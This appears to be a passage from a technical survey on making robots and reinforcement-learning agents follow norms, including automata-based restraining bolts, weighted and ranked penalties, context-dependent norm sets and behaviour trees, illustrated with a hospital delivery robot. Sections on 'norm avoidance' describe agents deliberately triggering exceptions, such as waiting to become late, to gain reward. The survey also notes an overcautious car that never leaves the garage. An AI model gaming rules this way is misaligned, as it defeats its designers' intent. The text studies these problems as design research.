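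De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It must give every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot can't identify individual guests or remember who has received what, but the bolt can. They argue that the robot can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the automaton's state, without access to the rest of the bolt's information.

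Their proof has a gap because it assumes that, given these two states, the features that only the bolt senses don't affect what happens next. Suppose the hospital forbids knocking when the patient is asleep, and only the bolt can sense whether the patient is asleep. The automaton's state shows whether the robot has already broken the rule, but not whether the patient is asleep now. Something the robot observed a few minutes earlier might help it guess, but a policy based only on the two current states would ignore that observation.

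The method worked in De Giacomo and colleagues' tests. In the arcade game Breakout, one bolt required two different agents to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, although neither agent's own state showed which bricks remained. The agent that could fire at the bricks trained for five minutes, and the one that could only bounce the ball trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall. The researchers chose these times so that the agents would always find a policy that obeyed the rule, though not necessarily the best one.

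The number of states explodes again when there are many rules. Each rule multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton, so ten rules with three automaton states each would turn the hospital's six states into 354,294. A single complicated rule can also add many states, because in the worst case the size of its automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that the automata for most norms stay manageable, because their size depends on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested.

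### When the robot cannot obey every norm

Suppose the hospital also has a norm against making noise near sleeping patients. The patient is asleep, and cleaners have closed the corridor for the next 20 time steps. If the robot knocks, it breaks the norm about noise. If it enters without knocking, it breaks the norm about knocking. If it waits, the medicine is late.

*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms. Some planners look for the policy most likely to satisfy every norm. In a conflict, that probability is zero for all policies, so these planners have no basis for preferring a minor violation to a serious one. Standard deontic logic has a similar problem, because two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory.

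Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend norms temporarily, at a cost. Each norm is a pair of an LTL formula and a positive weight that represents its importance. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If the robot keeps the norm, its automaton moves on as usual. If the robot suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as if the step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the weight. The violation cost of a whole course of behaviour is

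Σₜ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

Kasenberg describes the same quantity as the smallest number of steps one would have to delete to make the rest of the behaviour obey the norm, discounted and multiplied by the weight. A robot that spends three steps in a forbidden room therefore receives about three times the penalty of a robot that spends one step there.

The task has no separate reward and is treated as a norm like any other. In the hospital example, let the norm "the medicine is at the station" have a weight of 1, so that each step before delivery adds a penalty of 1. Let the rule about knocking have a weight of 3 and the norm about noise a weight of 5. Without discounting, the total penalty is 2 + 3 = 5 for entering silently, 3 + 5 = 8 for knocking first, and 20 + 4 = 24 for waiting for the corridor to reopen, so the robot enters silently. If the weights of 3 and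 5 were swapped, the penalty would be 7 for entering silently and 6 for knocking, so the robot would knock.

The planner works as follows:

1. It translates each norm into an automaton and combines all the automata with the MDP. Every action in this product includes a keep-or-suspend choice for each norm.
2. It finds the regions of the product in which the robot can remain forever while satisfying all the formulas, apart from the steps it suspends.
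3. Within each region, it uses value iteration to find the behaviour with the lowest expected violation cost.
4. It uses value iteration again to find the cheapest way to reach such a region from everywhere else.
5. As the robot acts, it reconsiders its earlier keep-or-suspend choices after every step, and picks the cheapest interpretation of its history so far.

Each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations, so four norms turn each ordinary action into 16. The number of states grows exponentially too, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms. The planner also needs the transition probabilities in advance.

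### A vacuum cleaner in four dilemmas

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a home with two rooms. A person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step and, in most of the tests, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The robot has a limited battery and can take only a limited amount of damage. It has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
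|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't fully obey because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. If the robot never stopped to recharge, it would soon be unable to clean at all. The planner calculates a lower penalty for short suspensions of the norm than for a permanent one, so the robot cleans for as long as it can and then recharges.

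The second scenario adds a puddle that would damage the robot but is harmless to people and evaporates in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 for leaving the puddle and 200 for vacuuming it up. The robot therefore waits, and if the person makes a mess in the other room while it waits, it goes and cleans that.

Next, there is broken glass on the floor, which would damage the robot and injure the person if they walked in. Ignoring it for even one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up at a cost of 200.

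In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance they will still be talking. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever, which adds a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and doesn't clean up.

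These choices seem reasonable, except perhaps leaving broken glass on the floor forever. But Kasenberg and Scheutz chose both the weights and the scenarios, so the tests show that the planner follows a set of priorities, not that the priorities are right. The weights also have consequences that they may not have intended. Damage to the robot has a weight of 200 and an injury has a weight of 40,000, so the robot would accept up to a 1 in 200 risk of injury to avoid damage to itself.

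### Should a future wrong count for less?

The decision to leave the glass also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, never cleaning it up costs 100. At 0.995, it would cost 200, and adding the expected 3.98 for the interruption would bring the total above the cost of vacuuming. The robot would then clean up the glass, even though the norms and their weights were the same.

Discounting gives less weight to later harms. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen in 528 steps is penalised slightly less than damage to the robot now. If each step took a second, the injury would be less than nine minutes away, and most people would not think it less serious because of that delay.

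Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting because the cost of a norm that the robot breaks forever would otherwise be infinite, though they call the validity of discounting debatable. One alternative is to plan for a fixed number of steps, but then nothing after the last step counts. Another is to minimise the average cost per step over an endless future, but then temporary violations don't matter, because the cost of one injury averaged over infinitely many steps is zero. The hospital robot avoids the problem as long as it plans one delivery at a time, because each delivery ends and the planner can count every violation in full.

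### Obligations after a violation, and exceptions

Some norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once the robot has broken another norm. AIhub gives the example of drivers, who should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind gets closer than that, they should slow down to leave more space in front. In the hospital, a robot that enters a room without knocking might have to apologise.

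A single logical formula works badly for such norms. Suppose the formula is "never enter without knocking, and if you do, apologise". Once the robot has entered without knocking, the formula is false whether or not the robot apologises, so a planner designed to satisfy the formula will not favour policies that include an apology.

The normative restraining bolts that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2024 solve this by giving each norm its own formula and penalty. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for entering without knocking and 3 for failing to apologise afterwards. If someone pushing a bed forces the robot into the room before it can knock, it has already lost the 5 points. It then loses 1 point if it takes the one step needed to apologise, or 3 if it leaves without apologising, so it apologises.

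Rewarding the robot for apologising would be a mistake, because it could then gain more by barging in and apologising than by knocking. With a bonus of 6, barging in and apologising would earn 8 − 5 − 1 + 6 = 8 points, one more than knocking.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a pair of norms like this on the merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. One norm required the merchant to avoid dangerous areas, and the other required it to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there. The researchers forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It could then enter a second one, which offered more resources, but it stayed out.

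This worked only because they reset the automaton after each violation. In the knocking example, the automaton stays in "violated" once the robot has entered unannounced. Over a whole shift, such an automaton would either penalise the robot at every later step or never register another violation. In both cases, entering unannounced again would add no further penalty. With the reset, each new violation carries the same penalty as the first.

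An exception to a norm can be modelled as a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking it. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got 100 back if it had no wood yet, so it took wood once and then stopped. The hospital robot could likewise get back the points it loses for entering a room if there is a medical emergency. The reward has to equal the penalty, because a larger one would give the robot a net gain for entering rooms during emergencies.

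The method also covers deadlines. One norm required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, with the violation formula "F (at home and ((not at market) U sunset))". When missing the deadline carried a penalty of 50 points, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route. Formulas in the original bolts could refer only to states. Neufeld and colleagues let them refer to actions too, which many norms require, including the one about knocking.

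### From a ranking to penalties

Deciding which norm should take priority in a conflict is often easier than finding a penalty for each norm by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues showed how to calculate the penalties from a ranking of the norms. Their ranked bolts give each norm its own reward function, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses one for all violations.

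They use a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The best policy has the fewest expected violations of the top norm. Lower norms only break ties, so the next norm matters only among policies that are equally good on the top one, and so on down the list. The method has four steps:

1. For each norm, it defines a value function that counts expected violations, discounted over time.
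2. It computes the policies that would be optimal for at least one choice of penalties.
3. From these, it selects the policy that the ranking puts first.
4. It uses a linear program to find the smallest total penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms never conflict, meaning that every state has an action that is best for all of them, then a single policy minimises violations of every norm. If the norms do conflict, some policy is still best according to the ranking, and an agent that learns the optimal policy for the calculated penalties will follow it. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result on strict rankings, because the penalties only have to make that policy optimal.

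In the main test, the merchant's highest-priority norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the other was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With just the norm about danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the dangerous area on the way to the market and then stayed out of another one where it could have collected more resources.

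The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though meeting the deadline was the more important norm. A version of the hospital example shows how this can happen. Suppose building work leaves only two routes to the station. One goes through two occupied rooms and is worth 7 points, and the other is a long detour through one occupied room and is worth 4. The robot can also refuse the delivery, for 0 points. The hospital ranks "make the delivery" above "stay out of occupied rooms", so the robot should take the detour.

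Let a be the penalty for refusing and b the penalty for each room entered. The detour beats the route through both rooms if 4 − b > 7 − 2b, so b must be greater than 3. It beats refusing if 4 − b > −a, so a must be greater than b − 4. With b just above 3, almost any positive a will do, because the robot already earns points for delivering. The norm about rooms needs a larger penalty because it works against the task. But the minimum for a rises with b. If someone later raised b to 10 to be on the safe side, a would have to be more than 6, or the robot would stop delivering.

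For the norms about danger and bandits, the algorithm found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, whereas the researchers had earlier chosen 5 and 120 by hand. However, the calculation for the two norms in the main test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the world was a small grid.

Separate value functions also let a designer switch norms on and off. In another test, permission to take wood came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the rest alone. Neufeld and colleagues switch a norm on or off by changing its weight when the agent chooses its actions, without retraining the agent. However, the stored values are calculated as if the agent will return to its old policy after the next step. Choosing actions this way can improve on the old policy under the new norms, but it may not find the best policy.

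### Weights or strict ranks

If norms are weighted, enough small violations outweigh a large one. In the vacuum-cleaning example, the robot would allow one injury to avoid more than 8,000 interruptions. A strict ranking rules this out, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many interruptions are as bad as an injury. But it ignores how much the options differ at each rank. If the hospital ranked silence above knocking and knocking above speed, the robot would delay a delivery by an hour to avoid the slightest extra chance of entering unannounced.

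As with a very large penalty, the robot may give up its task to avoid a small risk. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because its highest-priority norm is to avoid collisions.

They soften the ranking by scoring each policy as a whole:

score = (average reward ÷ highest possible reward) + Σᵢ b^rank(i) × (share of possible violations of norm i avoided)

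More important norms have higher rank numbers, and two norms can share a rank. The designer chooses b. At b = 1 the task and all the norms count equally, and as b grows the score approaches a strict ranking.

Suppose the hospital's original norm against entering occupied rooms applies, and on one corridor run in a hundred someone pushing a bed forces the robot into an occupied room. The robot earns about 6 of a possible 8 points by using the corridor, so that option scores about 0.75 + 0.99b. Refusing every delivery scores 0 + b. The robot delivers if b is less than 75 and refuses if it is more. Someone therefore still has to choose b, which sets how much risk a delivery is worth.

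A softened ranking is a set of weights with a fixed ratio between ranks. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10, so each rank counts ten times as much as the one below. The weights represent how much each norm matters. Neufeld and colleagues then searched for penalties that would produce a policy with a high score, trying 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms and training five agents on each combination. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't need to separate weights from penalties, because in their model the task is itself a norm and there is no other reward for the weights to outweigh.

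To test the method on a conflict, Neufeld and colleagues gave agents in Pac-Man one norm against eating ghosts and a more important one that required them to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. The best compromise is to eat exactly one. They trained agents with two standard methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN):

| Agent | Games with missed deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
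|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| PPO, both norms | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| DQN, both norms | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |

The PPO agent came close to the ideal, although it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. The DQN agent hardly ate any ghosts, so it often missed the deadline, and it lost most of its games. The learning method therefore made a large difference, even with the same norms and penalties. Another norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, required the agent to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. PPO agents broke it only about three times in 1,000 games, while eating about 1.1 ghosts per game.

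The researchers also varied b in a version of the game that allowed agents to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. As b increased, compliance with the deadline improved only slightly, and violations of the less important norm rose sharply. When agents learned from images of the screen, training failed for the conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the penalty for missing the deadline.

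### Robots that create their own exceptions

An exception gives the robot a reason to make the exception apply. Suppose the hospital lets the robot go through the patient room without knocking when a delivery is late, and a delivery counts as late after one wasted step. The robot can wait once at the pharmacy and then go through the room, which earns −1 + 8 = 7 points. This is more than the 6 points it earns by taking the corridor, and it breaks no rule.

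*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance. One example is people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. Another is a Pac-Man agent that must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Because ghosts are worth points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ones.

In the thesis, an agent is excused for using an exception in two cases. In the first, something other than the agent brought the exception about, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. In the second, the agent brought the exception about while pursuing a different goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal otherwise. As worded, the formal definition requires both excuses at once, but in the test cases either one is enough. An agent is responsible for an exception if it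 chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

The thesis proposes three strict rankings to prevent norm avoidance. Under Lex, the simplest, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions that it is responsible for, and only then maximises reward. Under Lex-C, the agent also prefers to reach more of its goals and, among the ways of reaching them, the most compliant one. Lex-O adds the second excuse, so an exception that arose on the way to another legitimate goal does not count against the agent.

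The tests consist of six small worlds without chance events. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can linger at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speed. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one world, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Lex failed when an obstacle blocked a car's road, driving on the pavement instead of taking a longer legal route.

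The same thesis supplies the definition, the worlds and the correct answers, so these results show that the rankings capture the definition. The thesis acknowledges that readers may disagree about one case, in which an agent shares energy with its neighbours and so becomes entitled to buy more. It also holds artificial agents to a higher standard than people. A person has the right to adopt a dog for any reason, but a robot has no such rights, so its designer can require it to follow a norm's purpose as well as its wording.

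In the hospital, Lex would stop the robot from waiting until it was late, and send it along the corridor. But it might also stop the robot from knocking if the designer writes the rule as "do not enter occupied rooms", with an exception if the robot has knocked. The robot brings about this exception itself, in one step, and could comply by taking the corridor instead. In the product MDP, knocking and then entering looks the same as waiting and then entering, and both are worth 7 points. If the designer instead writes "do not enter without knocking", a robot that knocks obeys the rule and needs no exception.

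Staff would see the difference at once, because a knock warns the patient and a wasted step helps no one, but the formulas don't contain this information. The thesis lists telling obligations from exceptions as an open problem, and expresses doubt that computation can easily solve it without more knowledge from experts. Until the problem is solved, the designer has to decide, for each condition that permits entry, whether the robot may bring it about on purpose.

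## Selecting the norms that apply in a context

A planner that tracks twenty norms needs a very large number of states, but only a few norms apply at any moment. A robot in an empty corridor doesn't need the rules about knocking or waking patients. If it can identify its context and load only the norms for that context, each planning problem stays small. People seem to do something similar, since most of the prescriptions they list for a scene are specific to that scene.

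### The norm cube

Malle and colleagues arrange a robot's norms in a cube whose dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic force. Each filled cell is a norm that assigns a force to one action in one context. Because an action has only one force in any context, a table of contexts by actions can hold the same information. With invented forces, part of the hospital's table might look like this:

| Context | Be quiet | Answer | Announce yourself |
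|---|---|---|---|
| In a patient's room | 0.6 | | |
| In a patient's room, and the patient asks a question | | 0.8 | |
| In a patient's room, delivering medicine | | | 0.7 |

The norm set for a context is one row of this table, or one slice of the cube. The robot treats actions with blank cells as irrelevant, so it doesn't have to check every action against every rule.

The 2020 chapter suggests starting with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway, a nurses' break room and a patient's room, which a neural network could recognise from photos or video. The robot would then learn to distinguish variants, such as a patient who is alone and one who has a visitor. Distinguishing variants resolves apparent contradictions between norms. For example, "be quiet" and "answer the question" conflict only if the robot ignores the patient's question when it identifies the context.

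But a patient might ask a question while the robot is delivering medicine, and the table would then need another row or a rule for merging two rows. Ten yes-or-no features of a patient's room would give 1,024 combinations. The table stays small only if most of these features don't affect the norms.

Recognising the context is a separate task. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, gives an agent a first-person image and an ordinary goal. The agent has to infer which unstated norm applies, such as keeping out of a private room or letting an elderly person go first. The benchmark scores achieving the goal and following the norm separately.

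Malle and colleagues propose a separate MDP for each norm set. This causes a problem in the hospital because the robot decides whether to enter the patient's room while it is still at the pharmacy. If the pharmacy's MDP contains only the pharmacy's norms, the robot loads the rule against being in the room only after it has entered. The chapter suggests arranging the MDPs in a hierarchy, since a robot passes through several contexts during a task. A higher-level planner could then compare the room with the corridor, including the penalties in each, before the robot sets off. The chapter does not work out the details.

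### Precomputed policies for sets of norms

Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues (2018) develop a modular normative MDP in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*. They object that the original normative MDP handles all norms together, so the state space explodes as norms are added, and changing one norm requires recalculating the whole model.

They describe a norm by eight components. The hospital's rule could have these entries:

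| Symbol | Component | Patient-room rule |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Type of norm | Prohibition |
| Σ | States where the robot considers it | Pharmacy and patient room |
| φₙ | Condition that the norm is about | The robot is in the patient room |
| φₐ | Activation condition | A patient is in bed there |
| φ_d | Deactivation condition | The patient leaves, or staff declare an emergency |
| σ | Sanction | A penalty of 5 points, with no limit on later actions |
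| δ | Issuing authority | The ward manager |
| π | Priority, where 1 is the highest | 2 |

(Here π stands for a priority, not a policy.) The set Σ includes the pharmacy because the robot chooses its route there.

Before the robot starts work, an algorithm prepares its policies:

1. It solves the task MDP without any norms.
2. For every possible set of norms, it checks whether there are states where all of them apply. If there are none, it skips the set.
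3. If norms in the set conflict, it keeps the one with the highest priority and drops the others.
4. It adds the penalties for the remaining norms to the task reward, solves the resulting MDP and stores the policy.

At every step, the robot works out which norms are active, looks up the policy for that set and takes the action it gives for the current state. When the patient's room is empty, the robot uses the task policy and goes through the room. When a patient is in bed, it uses the policy with the 5-point penalty and takes the corridor. The norms are still penalties, so the robot breaks one whenever it gains more by doing so than the penalty takes away.

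The size of the modular model depends on how many norms overlap. If the state recorded whether each of 20 norms was active, the hospital's six states would become about 6.3 million. If no more than two norms ever applied in the same place, the modular method would need at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 policies, each for a six-state MDP, and adding a norm would require at most 21 more. But if all 20 norms overlapped, it would need more than a million policies. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that the modular model then becomes as large as the full one.

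### Loops between policies

Each stored policy assumes that the same norms will apply for the rest of the task. When the robot moves into a place with different norms, it switches to a policy with different assumptions, and the two policies can send it back and forth.

Suppose cleaners are working in the middle stretch of the corridor, and a norm with a penalty of 2 points discourages robots from driving through. The robot considers this norm only in the first two stretches, and it can turn back from the first stretch to the pharmacy.

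At the pharmacy, only the patient-room norm is active. Entering the room is worth 8 − 5 = 3 points and taking the corridor is worth 6, so the robot takes the corridor. In the first stretch of the corridor, only the cleaning norm is active. Continuing is worth 7 − 2 = 5 points, while turning back and going through the room appears to be worth −1 + 8 = 7, because this policy has no penalty for entering the room. The robot therefore turns back. At the pharmacy, it switches policies again and takes the corridor.

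Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot check whether it is about to repeat an action in the same state. If so, it switches to a policy that accounts for all the norms involved in the loop. In the hospital, the corridor is worth 6 − 2 = 4 points under this policy and the room is worth 3, so the robot takes the corridor. It has already wasted two moves, so it earns 2 points instead of 4.

The repair works only if this combined policy is stored. But the algorithm skips sets of norms that share no states, and the two hospital norms share none. The designer would have to store more combinations or let the robot compute them when it detects a loop, which would reduce the saving.

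### Traffic and random tests

The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated road network with four parallel highways. The state consists of a vehicle's position and direction, and the norms cover driving direction, speed limits, stop signs and emergencies. In one test, the vehicle drove fast until it reached a highway with a low speed limit and then slowed down. It also obeyed a stop sign when the researchers added one. In a hospital emergency, it drove fast and ignored the sign because a norm with higher priority permitted it to.

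With only the direction norms in place, the vehicle headed for the second highway, turned round and reached its goal by the third. The policy for the third highway contained no information about the direction norm on the second. A planner with all the norms could have avoided the detour.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also averaged results over 50 trials with randomly generated transitions and norms, varying the number of norms. They solved the models with value iteration and with trust region policy optimisation, a method that improves a policy directly. For the full model, computation time grew exponentially with the number of norms, and their computer, which had 128 GB of memory, could not solve it for more than 20 norms. For the modular model with a fixed limit on how many norms could interact, computation time grew only polynomially.

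The modular policies earned somewhat less reward than the full model's policies, possibly because of loops. Both earned less as norms were added, since the agents had to take longer routes. A policy that ignored norms did much worse because of the penalties for violations.

Random norms avoid the bias of a hand-picked example, but they may overlap more or less often than a hospital's norms do. The benefit would be smaller than these averages in a ward where privacy, hygiene, noise and safety rules all apply in the same room.

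### Finding the active norms

A robot with hundreds of stored policies must select which one to use. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) adds a context tree to do this. Each node is a question about the scene, and the answer determines the next question. The end of each branch gives a priority for each type of norm, and the robot treats norms whose priorities exceed a threshold as active.

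An algorithm learned such a tree from people's ratings of household scenarios. It put the most informative question, whether there was danger, at the top. In dangerous scenes, the next question was where the robot was, followed in private rooms by whether there was an emergency. If there was little danger, the next question was about the robot's task. The questions along a branch can also be used to explain why the robot considered a norm active.

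Krishnamoorthy tested the approach in Minecraft, a video game. When a fire started on a kitchen stove and a child walked towards it, the robot led the child away and then put out the fire. When the child stayed away from the stove, the robot put out the fire first. The robot's priorities therefore depended on context, whereas the 2018 version had used one fixed ranking.

When a situation is missing from the tree, the robot uses the most similar one it knows. It treats two people as similar if they appear in similar scenarios, so a robot that has seen its owner cook, but has never seen a guest cook, applies the owner's norms to the guest. This could cause mistakes in a hospital, where nurses and visitors both stand beside beds and talk to patients, but a robot is allowed to discuss a patient's medicine with a nurse and usually not with a visitor.

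Exceptions to a norm can have their own exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* represents these as arguments that defeat one another. In its example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. A taxi is exempt because passengers need to get in, but the exemption fails if the taxi is off duty, there is a parking space nearby or the road is high-speed. The taxi company and the police can each contribute arguments, and if two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the contributors can decide which wins.

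### Learning when each norm matters

Guo and colleagues (2020) propose context-sensitive norm inverse reinforcement learning, which learns both the penalties and the activation rules from demonstrations. The model has one reward function for the task and one for each norm. An activation function looks at the state s and the context c and gives each reward function a score. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1. The robot can then plan with a weighted reward:

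R(s, c) = Σₖ φₖ(s, c) × Rₖ(s)

Here R₀ is the task reward, R₁ to R_K are the norm rewards, and φₖ is the score of reward function k. Alternatively, the robot can use only the reward function with the highest score.

The learner receives a record of an expert's states, contexts and actions. It adjusts the reward functions and the activation function, a small neural network, to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. It assumes the expert usually, but not always, chooses valuable actions. If the expert's action is much better than average under one reward function, the learner raises that function's score for the context.

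Observing the context instead of predicting it saves the most computation. Adding ten yes-or-no features of the context to the hospital's state would give 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 states, and one sweep of value iteration could take about 113 million operations. With five norms and the context kept separate, the robot solves six problems with six states each, which takes at most 6 × 108 = 648 operations per sweep. This limit grows linearly, by 108 operations for each additional norm.

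### A cocktail party and a marathon

Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waiter that has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen. Guests start wanting drinks or snacks at random times. The waiter should go to the nearest guest who wants something and avoid guests who don't. It learned from 500 demonstrations by a simulated expert, each up to 40 steps long. At first the waiter approached guests whether or not they wanted anything, but it eventually served and avoided guests about as often as the expert did.

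In the second scenario, a slow supply car follows a marathon runner along a three-lane track. If the runner is tired, they stop at a supply point for four time steps, and the car should reach them before they leave. If the runner isn't tired, the car should keep away from the supply point. The car learned to help as often as the expert and seldom got in the way.

The researchers compared their method with three standard forms of inverse reinforcement learning. With one guest or one supply point, all four methods learned to help every time, but two of the standard methods did not learn to avoid interrupting the runner. The standard methods' running time grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points, while the new method's grew linearly. The fastest standard method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, was still faster than the new method at the sizes tested. With five guests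 it also learned the waiter's task, but with five supply points it was worse at helping the runner.

These tests gave the learner the relevant context, including whether each guest wanted something, which a real waiter would have to infer from gestures or speech. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* objects that such methods embed norms in learned reward functions, so nobody can separately change the context in which a norm applies.

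### When the robot changes the context

The method assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the context, so they cannot change which norms are active. The marathon satisfies this assumption, since the runner moves on after four steps whether or not the car arrives. The cocktail party is less clear, because bringing a guest a drink would normally change whether the guest wants one.

Suppose the hospital has no norm against entering a particular room, but has a norm that robots must answer patients' questions. The patient in this room asks a question whenever a robot comes in, and answering takes three steps. While the robot is at the pharmacy, nobody is asking it anything, so the norm is inactive and the route through the room appears to be worth 8 points. Answering the patient reduces this to 5, one less than the corridor route. The robot makes the same mistake on every delivery because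 its planner cannot represent that entering the room activates the norm. More demonstrations wouldn't help unless they changed the rewards for the room itself.

Treating the context as fixed also makes the robot fail to plan for changes that it doesn't cause. If a porter is about to take the patient for an X-ray, waiting one step and then using the empty room would earn 7 points. A robot that plans as if the patient will stay takes the corridor and earns only 6.

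One benefit of the assumption is that a robot that treats lateness as outside its control has no reason to waste a step just to qualify for an exception for late deliveries. This holds only while the robot plans with a fixed context. A learning robot that received rewards for whole deliveries could still learn by trial and error to make itself late.

### Uncertain context

A robot at a closed door may not know which norms are active. Suppose entering the patient room is worth 8 points, minus a penalty of 5 if the room is occupied, and taking the corridor is worth 6. If the robot believes the room is occupied with probability p, entering is worth 8 − 5p points on average, which is better than taking the corridor if p is below 0.4. With a penalty of 20, the threshold would be 0.1.

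A system that reports only the most likely context loses this information. If the chance that the room is occupied is 0.45, the system reports that the room is empty and the robot goes in, even though entering is worth 5.75 points on average, which is less than taking the corridor. The robot therefore needs the probability itself, and that probability must be accurate. If the rooms it assigns a 30% chance of being occupied are occupied half the time, it will disturb many more patients than its designer intended.

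The robot can also gather information. Suppose it can spend one step listening at the door and find out for certain whether anyone is inside. It then earns 6 points after choosing the corridor or 8 after choosing the room, so listening is worth

−1 + 6p + 8(1 − p) = 7 − 2p

This is the best option when p is between 1/3 and 1/2. The robot should go straight in when p is below that range and take the corridor without listening when p is above it.

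Guo and colleagues' activation scores could represent uncertainty, but the result depends on what the robot averages. Suppose one reward function, with a score of 0.45, includes the 5-point penalty, and the other, with a score of 0.55, omits it. If the robot averages the rewards, the penalty becomes 2.25 and entering is worth 5.75, so the robot takes the corridor, which is worth 6. The paper's training equations instead average the values that each reward function gives to an action. Waiting is worth 5 points with the penalty and 7 without it, so its average is 6.1 and it appears to be the best choice.

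This equals the 6.1 points that listening is worth when p is 0.45. Averaging the values assumes that the next step will reveal the context. If waiting reveals nothing, the robot faces the same choice again and may stay at the pharmacy indefinitely.

Krishnamoorthy's context tree requires less computation. If the robot can't answer a question in the tree, it stops there and uses an intermediate set of priorities based on the questions it has already answered. This lets it act when it can't see the patient, but those priorities may reflect how often rooms were occupied in the training scenarios rather than on this ward. Krishnamoorthy leaves planning under partial observability to future work.

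### Behaviour trees

In *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?*, Malle and colleagues examine the cognitive and social properties of human norms and consider which of them a robot's architecture can implement. They argue that behaviour trees are a promising approach with unsolved challenges.

In a behaviour tree, a sequence node runs its branches in order and fails if any of them fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. *Good Things Come in Trees* (2024) uses this structure for robots that fetch items for people. Before choosing a response, a robot checks what it knows about the person's identity and emotions, the previous request and the surroundings. If it lacks this information, it tries to get it from its sensors.

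If the hospital lets the robot enter an occupied room after knocking, but forbids knocking when the patient is asleep, a fallback node could have three branches:

1. Check that the room is empty, then go through it.
2. Check that the patient is awake, knock, then go through the room.
3. Take the corridor.

The second branch guarantees that the robot knocks before it enters, without the product MDP that a planner would need. Each norm is also a separate, visible part of the program, so staff can see which check led to the robot taking the corridor, and an engineer can add a branch for emergencies without recalculating any values. If the robot repeats the checks as it works, it can respond when a patient returns or falls asleep.

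The tree ranks the options but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. When all routes are open, its ranking matches their values of 8, 7 and 6 points. But if building work adds ten moves to the corridor route and the patient is asleep, the tree still sends the robot along the corridor, for a total of −4 points. An MDP with a penalty of 5 for entering without knocking would send it through the room, for a total of 3. Staff might prefer the tree's choice for a routine delivery and the MDP's choice for an urgent one. Someone would have to add another branch to the tree to handle urgent deliveries that way.

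Uncertainty causes a similar problem, because the check that the room is empty needs a yes or a no. A designer who wants the robot to take account of probabilities has to set a threshold by hand. If entering an occupied room carries a penalty of 5, the robot should take the corridor when the probability that the room is occupied is above 0.4. If the corridor becomes one move longer, this threshold rises to 0.6. An MDP planner recalculates it from the new map, but an engineer has to find and change the number in the tree.

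A behaviour tree could check the context and choose the norm set, and an MDP could then plan the route using the penalties for those norms. The tree would still have to select the patient-room norm before the robot left the pharmacy.

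## Learning norms from people

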